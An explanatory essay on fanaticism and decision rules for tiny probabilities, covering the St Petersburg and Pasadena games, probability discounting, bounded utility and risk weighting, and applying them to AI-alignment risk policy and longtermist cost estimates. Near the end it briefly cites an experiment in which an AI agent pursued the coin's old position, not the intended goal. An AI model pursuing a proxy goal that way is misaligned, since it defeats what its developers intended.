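The third premise is arithmetic. After 1,000 cuts of 1%, a certainty becomes a chance of 0.99^1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. After 2,750 cuts, it is one in a trillion. The first premise implies that each gamble in the series is better than the one before, and the second implies that the last is therefore better than the first. This holds however good the starting prize is and however small the final probability, so the conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

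The argument doesn't multiply probabilities by values. Anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion has to reject either transitivity or the first premise, and rejecting the first premise is called timidity.

### What each way out costs

A timid person believes that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Suppose she thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas ask her to imagine that the 10% depends on a raffle. If the right ticket comes up, a machine saves 1,000 people. An improved machine would save 10,000, or 999 in the 1% of cases when it fails, which is surely better. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 improvements, the machine offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and saves nobody when it fails. The timid person has to say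 that one of these steps was not an improvement, although each saves ten times as many people in nearly every winning case and at worst one fewer.

Timidity can also make a decision here depend on people in another galaxy whom nobody can affect. The table shows the number of lives in each of three possible situations, where q is one trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
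|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives, whatever we do | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives added by option B | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives added by option C | N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with B | n | n | 0 |
| Total with C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Option C adds a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. But when we count total lives, C slightly reduces the probability of a good outcome, from p + q to p. A timid theory implies that in some case of this form, C is no better than B, even though C would obviously be better if the distant galaxy were empty.

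*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, recommends adding up the small drops in probability until their total matters. Someone who does this must still refuse the devil at some point, and the post's author accepts that.

Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But suppose she pays the devil a penny for each of the 50,000 trades, and then another penny to exchange the last ticket for the first. She has her original ticket back and has lost $500. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, think there are independent reasons to doubt transitivity. Most consider transitivity the hardest premise to give up.

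Recklessness has costs beyond the bad odds, and the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in the eighteenth century, shows one of them. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads. If that happens on the first flip she wins 2, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Every possible result adds 1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

so the game has an infinite expected value, although the chance of winning more than 1,000 is only about 1 in 500. Nearly all of that value comes from prizes that nobody will ever see. If the game ended after 40 flips, with a top prize of about 1.1 trillion, it would be worth just 40.

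If the prizes are amounts of value, not money, the game is, oddly, better than every one of its possible outcomes, because each outcome is finite. Suppose you and I each own a St Petersburg gamble. The two are equally good beforehand, but however yours turns out, you would want to exchange your winnings for my unplayed gamble. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory has a problem of this kind, whether or not it uses expected value. A reckless person who keeps transitivity must deny one of two principles. One is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than each of the other's outcomes. The other is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

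Recklessness also brings back Pascal's original wager. If a small enough chance of a large finite prize is better than anything certain, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles moral uncertainty by averaging across moral theories must act recklessly if she gives any credence to a reckless theory. The same thing happened with discount rates, where 1% credence in a very low rate determined almost the whole average.

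### Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad of these options. He says people find it absurd, but their intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He is right that ignoring a 1% chance is a mistake. It doesn't follow that ignoring a 1 in 10^100 chance is also a mistake, so his argument only weakens the case against fanaticism.

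Wilkinson's positive arguments are stronger. One is a dilemma about scale. If one gamble is better than another, doubling every amount of value in both should not reverse the ranking. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either deny this or be extremely sensitive to probability. In the second case, there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

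He then adapts an old objection from population ethics. If we should maximise average wellbeing, whether to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem. Suppose a woman can save one life for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving an enormous number. She rejects fanaticism, and thinks the gamble is no better than saving the one life, however large that number is. But the total value of the world also includes everything that happened in ancient Egypt, and she is very uncertain how much value that was.

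For any level of total value, we can ask how likely each option is to reach it. Saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by less than one life. The gamble makes the difference in one in a million of *all* the cases where the rest of the world falls short. If her uncertainty about Egypt is spread widely enough, the gamble has the better chance at every level. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak and very thick tails. Its spread in this case would have to be at least a million lives.

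According to the principle of stochastic dominance, an option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Almost every theory of rational choice includes this principle, even those that allow for risk aversion. By this principle, the woman must take the gamble because of what she doesn't know about Egypt, although she would otherwise have had no reason to take it. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection.

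In the Indology Objection, she is uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley instead, and could settle the question with years of research. She knows that whatever figure she found, she would no longer consider the gamble better, but until she does the research, she has to consider it better. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, and it is certainly uncomfortable to hold a view you know you would drop whatever you learned.

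These cases may not be far-fetched. Wilkinson reports an argument by Tarsney that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the shape these cases require. If so, stochastic dominance alone would favour many long shots at odds down to one in a billion or less, and rejecting fanaticism would change less in practice than opponents of fanaticism hope. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) adds that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three modest principles: betterness never runs in a circle, a weak form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be made better or worse.

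### The fanatic has the same problems

Russell replies that the principles behind these objections also count against fanaticism. The argument about distant galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better. He tests separability with three gambles whose outcomes are numbers of happy lives. The outcomes depend on the flip, n, on which a St Petersburg coin first lands heads, and on a separate bonus coin.

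| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2^n | 1 | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 2^(n+1) |
| Tails | 2^n | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 1 | 2^(n+1) |

W gives 2 lives with a probability of a half, 4 with a quarter, 8 with an eighth, and so on. X and Y each give 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and a copy of it in a distant galaxy must then be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together give exactly twice as many lives as W in every case, the same total as W and its copy, so separability leads to a contradiction.

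The fanatic has an Indology problem too. Each of the two owners of St Petersburg gambles knows that they would prefer the other's gamble after learning the outcome of their own, yet neither prefers it now. Russell finds that restricted versions of both principles can still support fanaticism if we strengthen the other assumptions. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and writes that all the consistent views that emerge are "very strange".

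Russell's reply weakens Wilkinson's claim that only the opponents of fanaticism have absurd commitments. It is a much weaker objection to the arguments about the devil's tickets and the improving machines, because his contradiction arises only when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes, and every gamble in those arguments has a finite number.

### When the future has no expected value

Infinite sums cause worse trouble when losses are possible as well as gains. In the Pasadena game, someone again flips a coin until it lands on heads. She wins 2 if that happens on the first flip, loses 2 if it happens on the second, wins 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, the results add up to

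1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

In that order the sum is about 0.69. If we add the same numbers by repeatedly taking one gain and then two losses, the sum is about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. A gamble's outcomes have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the same is true of humanity's future. His simplest argument is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game with real value at stake, and that any probability of this above zero makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. He admits we may be entitled to rule this out. His main argument starts from a date beyond which we have no specific evidence about events. He models civilisation after that date as separate clusters of people that can multiply, and concludes that the distribution of total value has no expected value.

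The person who considered every constant level of extinction risk equally likely, and so expected infinitely many centuries, could have the same problem. If terrible futures are as open-ended as good ones, her expected value is one infinity minus another, which is undefined.

If value counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs, and if we may compare options only by expected total value, then no option is ever better than another, and the usual argument for longtermism gives no reason to choose one over another. We could instead compare options by the expected difference between them. For example, a game that always pays one more than the St Petersburg game is better by exactly one, though both have infinite expected value. Wilkinson thinks that no existing repair of this kind can handle the future's distribution, and proposes a stronger one that would rescue longtermism. He also notes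 that aversion to risk could make the options comparable again, though this might undermine longtermism. With either approach, simply multiplying p × V still assumes that V exists, which is a substantive assumption for the undiscounted future.

### The dismal theorem

Economists met a related problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns disasters with a fat tail, whose probability falls only slowly as they get more severe. Limited data produce such tails because people who don't know how widely outcomes vary can't rule out extreme ones.

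Suppose η is 2, so that if people's consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to them. Suppose also that the chance of such a fall is 1%, and that each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely. An extra dollar guaranteed in the future is then worth

1% × 100 + 0.1% × 10,000 + 0.01% × 1,000,000 + … = 1 + 10 + 100 + …

from the disasters alone. (These are illustrative numbers, not Weitzman's.) The sum has no limit, so society should give up almost anything today to secure a little consumption in the worst cases. With a thinner tail, on which the chance of each further fall shrank by more than a factor of 100, the sum would be finite.

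William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition absurd because it would justify an enormous payment to deflect an asteroid, no matter how unlikely the impact. He also expected people to learn about a developing disaster and change course before the worst happened.

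A finite value of a statistical life removes the infinity, because no fall in consumption can then be worse for people than losing their lives. If the sum in the example stops when consumption reaches a thousandth of today's level, the disasters contribute 111. If it stops at a millionth, they contribute 111,111. Weitzman had included a limit of this kind in his model, and he replied that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is.

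If only living people count, the value of preventing extinction is capped. At $10 million a life, removing a one in a billion risk of everyone's death is worth one cent to each American, or about $3.3 million for the whole country. That figure values the future at 40 world-years. At 1,000 world-years, the same reduction is worth 25 cents a person, and at a million world-years, $250.

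## What rules would stop tiny probabilities from deciding, and what do they cost?

Two choices help to compare the rules that philosophers have proposed. The first, the long shot, means giving up 0.1 world-years for a 10^-20 chance of a future worth 10^24 world-years. Its expected value is 10,000 world-years, 100,000 times the amount given up. The second, the example policy, also means giving up 0.1 world-years, and it cuts the risk of alignment failure from 1% to 0.9%. If the future is worth 1,000 world-years, the policy's expected benefit is 1 world-year. Anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by values should take both, but many people would like to refuse the long shot and still accept the policy.

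### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, also suggested a way out of it. In a letter of 1714 he wrote that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Two philosophers have recently revived the idea. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore such probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that she should. In the simplest version, she picks a threshold t, drops every outcome less likely than t, and averages over the rest:

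Value = (sum of p × v) ÷ (sum of p), counting only outcomes with p ≥ t

The rule's main attraction is that it stops Pascal's mugger without requiring anyone to care less about future people or about very large benefits.

Supporters of ignoring tiny probabilities disagree about the threshold by a factor of more than a hundred billion. Kosonen recounts that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable men of that age ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a little below the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times running, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds. All three thresholds would exclude the long shot but keep both the 1% risk and the policy's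 effect of 0.1 percentage points.

No threshold excludes all the absurd bets and nothing else. Under Buffon's threshold, a government would ignore a 1 in 20,000 risk of everyone's death, or 400,000 expected deaths. Under Monton's, a one in a quadrillion chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends gradually reducing the weight of small probabilities to zero, which removes the sudden jump but still requires choosing a threshold.

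Ignoring small probabilities also makes the result depend on how outcomes are divided. Alignment failure could happen in countless ways, and if somebody lists 10,000 of them with a probability of one in a million each, every one falls below Buffon's threshold and the whole 1% is ignored. The natural remedy is to count equally good outcomes as one. This fails when values vary continuously, as when someone throws a dart at a board on which every point pays a slightly different amount, because each point then has a probability of zero. The forum post therefore merges outcomes of similar value until each group is likely enough to count. It concedes that it has no solution for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the one before.

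The simple rule can also favour an option that is plainly worse. Kosonen's example uses a threshold of 3%, and the two gambles depend on the same draw:

| Chance | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 49% | $0 | $0 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But $100 has a probability of only 1% in A and 2% in B, so the rule drops it from both. That leaves A with an average of 0.50/0.99 × $10, or $5.05, and B with 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5.00.

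Dropping unlikely *events* instead of unlikely outcomes avoids this result but can produce circular preferences. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the rule ignores events with a probability below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. Under this rule, A is better than B because its 2% chance of $1,000 counts and is worth $20. B is better than C because C's 1% chance of $1,000 is ignored. But C is better than A. Comparing them makes 1 and 2 separate events, since C pays $1,000 only on 1. Each is too unlikely to count, and C pays $1 more than A on every other number.

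Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more careful version, tail discounting, though they later criticise it. Someone using it ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts the threshold probability off each end, and averages the rest, using the cut-off parts only to break ties. In the first example, A and B now tie at $5.11, and B wins the tie-break. She refuses the long shot because its prize lies in the extreme tail. With Buffon's threshold, she cuts only 0.01% from the worst end, and the policy keeps nearly all its value.

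### Paying for nothing

Tail discounting has its own drawback, which Kosonen shows with a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. Suppose a woman's threshold is 1%, and she holds a ticket for a draw. The ticket has a 98% chance of paying $1. Otherwise it leads to a coin toss that pays her $1 on heads and costs her $1 million on tails. This gives her a 99% chance of gaining $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The loss lies entirely in the worst 1%, so she ignores it.

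She also knows that if the draw leads to the coin toss, somebody will offer to cancel the toss at no charge. She will accept, because by then the chance of ruin will be 50%, far above her threshold. Keeping the ticket therefore gives her a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. After she cuts 1% from each end, this is worth 0.97/0.98 of a dollar, or 98.98 cents.

Somebody then offers, for one cent, to make sure that she never gets the chance to cancel. If she pays, she has a 99% chance of gaining 99 cents and a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a cent. She ignores the loss again and values this at 99 cents, slightly more than 98.98 cents, so she pays. She has paid for a 1% chance of ruin, and she could have had the same gamble for nothing by turning down both offers.

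She could instead resolve in advance to refuse the cancellation. But she would then have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million, or any larger sum, when she could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen (2024) thinks no reasonable view recommends that, and concludes in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that this case undermines the whole approach.

The fault exists even without such an exploiter, whom nobody is likely to meet. The woman would exchange a 2% chance of getting nothing for a 1% chance of a dollar and a 1% chance of losing any sum, however large. With a threshold of 1%, this would be a disastrous way to think about extinction, but with a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, the same fault hardly ever affects a real decision.

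Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads to verdicts as fanatical as those it should prevent or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid this dilemma.

Small probabilities also add up across people. Kosonen imagines a man firing into the air at a crowded celebration, which gives everybody a moment's excitement. If there are 10,000 people in the crowd and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit, Buffon's threshold lets each of them ignore the danger, so the shot is better for everyone. Yet there is an even chance that it hits someone. A person who discounts small probabilities must therefore judge the risk to the crowd as a whole and give up the principle that whatever is better for each person is better overall.

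One variant drops the threshold and has you ignore whatever you know will not happen. You presumably know that the mugger has no magic powers. But new evidence can make you lose such knowledge. Someone might know that she will not guess all seven lottery numbers, but no longer know it once five of her numbers have come up. Kosonen shows that a swindler can exploit this too, by offering to exchange a ticket that pays for five numbers for one that pays only for seven.

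### A ceiling on value

Another rule keeps every probability and limits how good an outcome can be. A simple formula with this effect is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

where x is the amount of good in world-years and k sets how quickly extra good loses importance. The score u approaches 1 but never reaches it. If k is 1,000, a world with 1,000 world-years of good in it scores 0.63, and one with 10,000 scores 0.99995.

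The ceiling stops the mugger because no prize he names, however large, can be worth more than 1, so the long shot adds at most 10^-20 to the expected score. Giving up 0.1 world-years lowers the score by far more, about 0.0001 from a starting point of zero and still a few billionths in a world that already has 10,000.

A limit on utility is also the standard position in decision theory. Kosonen points out that the usual axioms for expected utility, which include transitivity, imply such a limit. Someone who accepts it can therefore keep maximising expected utility without choosing a threshold, and she has a principled reason to turn down the devil's offers at some point.

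Near the ceiling, however, even huge gains barely raise a world's score. Suppose a world contains 10,000 world-years of good life, and somebody could add another 10,000, enough for a trillion lives of 80 years. That would raise its score by only 0.000045. A person with this ceiling would refuse the offer if it came with more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing what the world already had. In another of Kosonen's examples, a coin toss creates a great many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. If the number of happy lives is already large enough, multiplying it many times over is not worth a second headache on tails.

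The value of the past can then determine which of two present-day programmes scores higher. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the past was worth 10,000 world-years and a 1% chance that it was worth nothing. One programme adds 10,000 world-years if the past was good, and the other adds 10 if it was worthless. If k is 1,000, the second programme has more than twice the expected score, even though it has only a 1% chance of helping and would add a thousandth as much.

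If there is also a floor on how bad an outcome can be, further misery matters less and less. It could then be worth accepting a 50% chance of vastly more unhappy lives to get a 50% chance of one more lollipop. A total utilitarian who adopts a ceiling must also sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

The policy passes with this formula. If k is 1,000, its benefit is about 17 times the loss it causes, compared with ten times without a ceiling. The ceiling reduces the value of humanity's future, but it reduces the loss from the policy by a larger proportion, because losing 0.1 world-years matters little in a world that survives and has 1,000. The policy would fail only if someone applied the ceiling to the future alone, set it below 100 world-years, and counted the present generation's loss in full.

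### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

A cautious person may think that the millionth life matters as much as the first and still dislike gambling with lives. Expected utility has no room for this attitude, since it can represent caution only by making later lives count for less. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes x₁ (the worst) to xₙ (the best),

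REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(P(xₙ)) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

If r(p) is p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p², good outcomes that are less than certain count for less. An even chance of saving 9 or 11 lives is then worth 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5, so saving 10 for certain is better.

At a probability of 10^-20, r(p) is 10^-40, so the long shot's prize of 10^24 is worth practically nothing. But the rule only means that the mugger has to promise a larger prize. As Beckstead and Thomas note, a large enough prize will still overcome any positive weight, and here a prize above 10^39 world-years would be enough.

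For the policy, risk weighting at first seems to strengthen the case. If survival guarantees a future worth 1,000 and extinction is worth nothing, raising the chance of survival from 99% to 99.1% is worth

(0.991² − 0.99²) × 1,000 = 1.98 world-years

which is nearly twice its ordinary expected value. Richard Pettigrew, in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), argued that risk aversion can have the opposite effect. Extinction is not the worst thing that could happen, because a surviving humanity might have a future full of suffering, and a risk-averse utilitarian who gives that possibility extra weight may have to prefer extinction.

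The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Pettigrew's. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 5% chance of a magnificent future worth 25,000 world-years, a 1% chance of a miserable one worth −25,000, and a 94% chance of a mediocre one worth roughly nothing. The average is still 1,000, so the policy still has an expected benefit of 1 world-year. It raises the chance of the magnificent future from 4.95% to 4.955%, and of the miserable one from 0.99% to 0.991%. When r(p) is p², the first change counts for about a tenth of its usual weight and the second for about double. By this measure, the policy makes things worse by 0.37 world-years, even before counting its cost.

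Critics can dispute the numbers, but even if the chance of misery were lowered to one in 1,000, the policy would be worth 0.07 world-years, still less than it gives up. The risk weighting also penalises the policy because most of the future's value would then depend on an outcome with a 5% chance. Anyone using this rule therefore needs to know how the future's value is distributed, because the same average of 1,000 can lead to opposite verdicts.

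In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao objects to risk aversion in moral choices generally. Zhao argues that if we consider a choice as part of a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we always pick the option with the highest expected value, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This is convincing for a hospital or a road agency, but less convincing for extinction, where the decisions are few and a single loss ends the series.

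For a risk-averse person, making the miserable future less likely is also a better option than favouring extinction. In the example, halving its probability would be worth about 246 world-years to her. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives her much more reason to care about what kind of future an AI policy produces than to welcome extinction.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2020), Tarsney proposed a much weaker requirement, that a rational person may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. Wilkinson used the same test in his argument about ancient Egypt. The view's great advantage is that it needs no other, more disputed principle.

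By itself the principle seems far too weak. It doesn't even require her to prefer a 99% chance of saving a million lives to saving one life for certain, because the gamble is slightly less likely to save at least one life. But as in the Egypt case, her uncertainty about everything else of value in the universe lets many more gambles dominate.

The effect is easy to calculate if her uncertainty has the shape of a two-sided exponential curve, with a sharp peak and an average distance b from it. (This is one convenient shape among many.) A chance p of gaining V then dominates a certain gain of v when

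p × (1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−v/b)

If b is much larger than V, this is almost the same as pV ≥ v, so she has to follow expected value. But however large V is, the left side can't exceed p, so she is free to refuse the gamble whenever p is below about v/b. A person with a ceiling on value would make the same comparison, with b in place of k, but nothing here assumes that value has a ceiling.

The policy has a v of 0.1 world-years and changes the probability by 0.001, so it dominates doing nothing if b is above about 100 world-years. Most people's uncertainty about the rest of the universe is surely wider than that, because nobody knows whether any other planet has ever had a civilisation. The long shot is required only if b is at least 10^19 world-years, equivalent to ten billion civilisations of our size each lasting a billion years.

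As Kosonen reports, Tarsney concludes that people are often free to decline gambles such as Pascal's mugging but must still follow expected value in more ordinary cases. A weakness of this view is that the boundary between the two depends on cosmology. If astronomers found good evidence that intelligent life might be very common, b could rise by many orders of magnitude, and people would have to take long shots they had been free to decline. The view is also very permissive at tiny probabilities, since it lets people either refuse a long shot or sacrifice a great deal for it.

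### Accepting the long shots

Someone can also keep expected value with no upper limit and take both options. She then doesn't have to choose a threshold, a ceiling or a risk function, and she can cite arguments by Wilkinson and others that every alternative has absurd results.

Kosonen describes a money pump that works on fanatics too. Suppose a fanatic owns a St Petersburg gamble that always pays $1 more than the standard one. After she learns her winnings, someone will offer to swap them for a new standard gamble, for a $100 fee. She will accept, because any finite amount she has won is worth less to her than the gamble. Before the draw, she can pay $50 to prevent that offer. She prefers her improved gamble minus $50 to a standard one minus $100, so she pays, although she could have kept her gamble for free by refusing both offers. The fanatic still has some advantage, because this pump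 needs a prize with no upper limit, whereas the one against tail discounting needs only a coin and a million dollars.

Her greater problem is practical, because she has to weigh the chance of the opposite result, as Pascal does with his mugger. If an equally large disaster is 1% less likely than success, the long shot is still worth 100 world-years in expectation, a thousand times what she would give up for it. But her decision then depends on a difference of 10^-22 between two probabilities, which no conceivable evidence could establish.

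### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these rules start from definite probabilities, but for AI many people would only commit to a range. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a now famous test of how people react to this. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, which makes no sense if they assign a single probability to each colour in the second. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal rule for it in 1989:

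Value of an option = its lowest expected value across all the probabilities one considers reasonable

Suppose the risk of alignment failure could reasonably be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Without the policy, the lowest expected value of the future is 90% of 1,000, or 900 world-years. If the policy cuts the risk by a tenth, the lowest value is 910 minus the policy's cost of 0.1, or 909.9. That is 9.9 world-years more than without the policy, so uncertainty about the risk strengthens the case for it. But if the policy's effect is also uncertain, and might be nothing, its lowest value is 899.9, which is 0.1 world-years worse than doing nothing.

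The rule is attractive because officials do not have to invent a precise probability, but their decision now depends on the range they choose. The rule also treats promises and threats very differently. If the long shot's probability could be anything from zero to 10^-20, the lowest expected value of paying is a loss of 0.1 world-years, so someone following the rule refuses. If a mugger instead threatens to destroy 10^24 world-years, with the same range of probabilities, the lowest expected value of refusing is a loss of 10,000 world-years, so she pays him. She evaluates the threat at the highest probability in the range, which makes it count as worse than it would under expected value with any lower one.

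### The rules compared

Probability discounting, a ceiling on value and stochastic dominance all allow people to refuse the long shot. They don't change the verdict on the 1% risk unless someone chooses an unusually high threshold, an unusually low ceiling or a very narrow background. Risk weighting and ambiguity aversion can reverse that verdict, but they do so because survival might turn out badly or the policy might not work, not because 1% is small.

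| Rule | 10^-20 chance of 10^24 world-years | Policy that cuts a 1% risk to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without limit | Accept | Accept |
| Probability discounting, with any of the three thresholds | Refuse | Accept |
| Ceiling on value, with k = 1,000 | Refuse | Accept |
| Risk weighting, with r(p) = p² | Refuse, but accept a prize above 10^39 | Accept if survival guarantees a good future, refuse if most of the value depends on an unlikely one |
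| Stochastic dominance | Free to refuse if b is below about 10^19 world-years | Must accept if b is above about 100 world-years |
| Ambiguity aversion | Refuse a promise, give in to a threat | Accept if only the size of the risk is uncertain, refuse if the policy might do nothing |

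## Are the probabilities in AI policy tiny?

Someone who ignores chances of one in a trillion can still worry about a 5% risk of alignment failure. But no one can eliminate that whole risk. A person can vote for, work for or donate to a programme that might reduce it, and the chance that any of these actions prevents the catastrophe is far below 5%.

Suppose p is 5% and a government programme removes a tenth of the risk. The programme then has a 1 in 200 chance of averting a catastrophe. If returns are proportional, a grant that pays for a ten-thousandth of the programme has a 1 in 2 million chance. The table also includes a researcher who does a thousandth of the programme's work, and a voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether the programme goes ahead. The last column counts only people now alive.

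| | Probability | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 1 in 20 | |
| The programme averts the catastrophe | 1 in 200 | 40 million |
| One researcher's career averts it | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
| One grant averts it | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| One vote averts it | 1 in 2 billion | 4 |

Returns can be proportional to funding even if each grant doesn't contribute a small, identifiable piece of safety. The programme might work only if its funding passes some unknown level, and each grant would then have the same small chance of being the one that takes funding past that level.

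Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude everything an individual can do for the programme, but not the programme itself. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion would exclude nothing in the table. People who ask whether the probabilities in AI policy are tiny are therefore asking different questions if they have different rows in mind.

### The charge of Pascal's mugging

In a 2015 Vox article, written after he attended an effective altruism conference at Google, the journalist Dylan Matthews compared concern about AI to Pascal's mugging. He imagined a wizard who says humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell. Anyone who multiplies the minuscule probability that he is telling the truth by the number of possible future people has to pay. Matthews thought the case he had heard for putting AI risk above other causes could justify almost anything in the same way.

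The philosopher Dylan Balfour made a similar point about extinction risk in general, in a 2021 story that Kosonen retells. A stranger in a pub says that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The brewery that makes the pub's ale is also working on a vaccine, but it needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The stranger adds that the future of humanity will mug Pascal every waking moment of his life, since anything he does might make extinction slightly more or less likely. (Kosonen mentions the natural reply, that the £2 would do more good at an organisation working to reduce such risks.)

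The comparison fits AI less well if the mugger's offer is suspect because Pascal has only the mugger's word for it. The evidence about AI comes from many independent people, and some of it is experimental, like the agent that ran to the coin's old position. Most of this evidence concerns the early steps towards a catastrophe, so it can't establish that p is 5%, but it is much better than a stranger's promise.

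The mugger also chooses his prize after hearing how little Pascal believes him. Some longtermist calculations come uncomfortably close to this, because their enormous stakes depend on humanity settling other galaxies. A simple check is to count only the 8 billion people now alive, a number nobody chose to offset doubts about AI. With that stake, the programme in the table still saves 40 million lives in expectation.

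Finally, for every mugger who would reward Pascal for paying, he can imagine another who would punish him for it, and he has hardly any reason to think either is more likely. AI policy resembles the mugging more closely in this respect, because a well-meant policy can raise the risk it was supposed to lower.

Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, has also argued for decades that AI is dangerous. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013), he disowned any argument about existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge stake. If a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, he wrote, there should be another with a larger chance, and people should work on that one. He considers an AI catastrophe very likely, and some safety researchers put the probability at 10% or 50%. If any of these estimates is right, the case for taking the danger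 seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

Critics can reply that p is the wrong probability to use. A donor can choose whether to make her grant but not whether the risk exists, and the chance that her grant changes the outcome is 1 in 2 million even if p is 5%. The critics are right to distinguish expected loss from the value of a policy.

### What a billion dollars might buy

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) start with a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative. They assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would eliminate at least 1% of this risk, lowering it by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

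If the effect is proportional, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. How much good that does depends on how many people would otherwise live in the future:

| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (their main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 100 |

The restricted estimate leaves out digital minds and the settlement of space. The calculation assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one. For comparison, malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

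Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures. The catastrophes they consider include a dictator using AI to make his rule permanent, so not all are alignment failures. They also treat the field's neglect as crucial to their argument. When they wrote, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it. As a field grows, its best projects get funded, so the next billion dollars probably achieves less.

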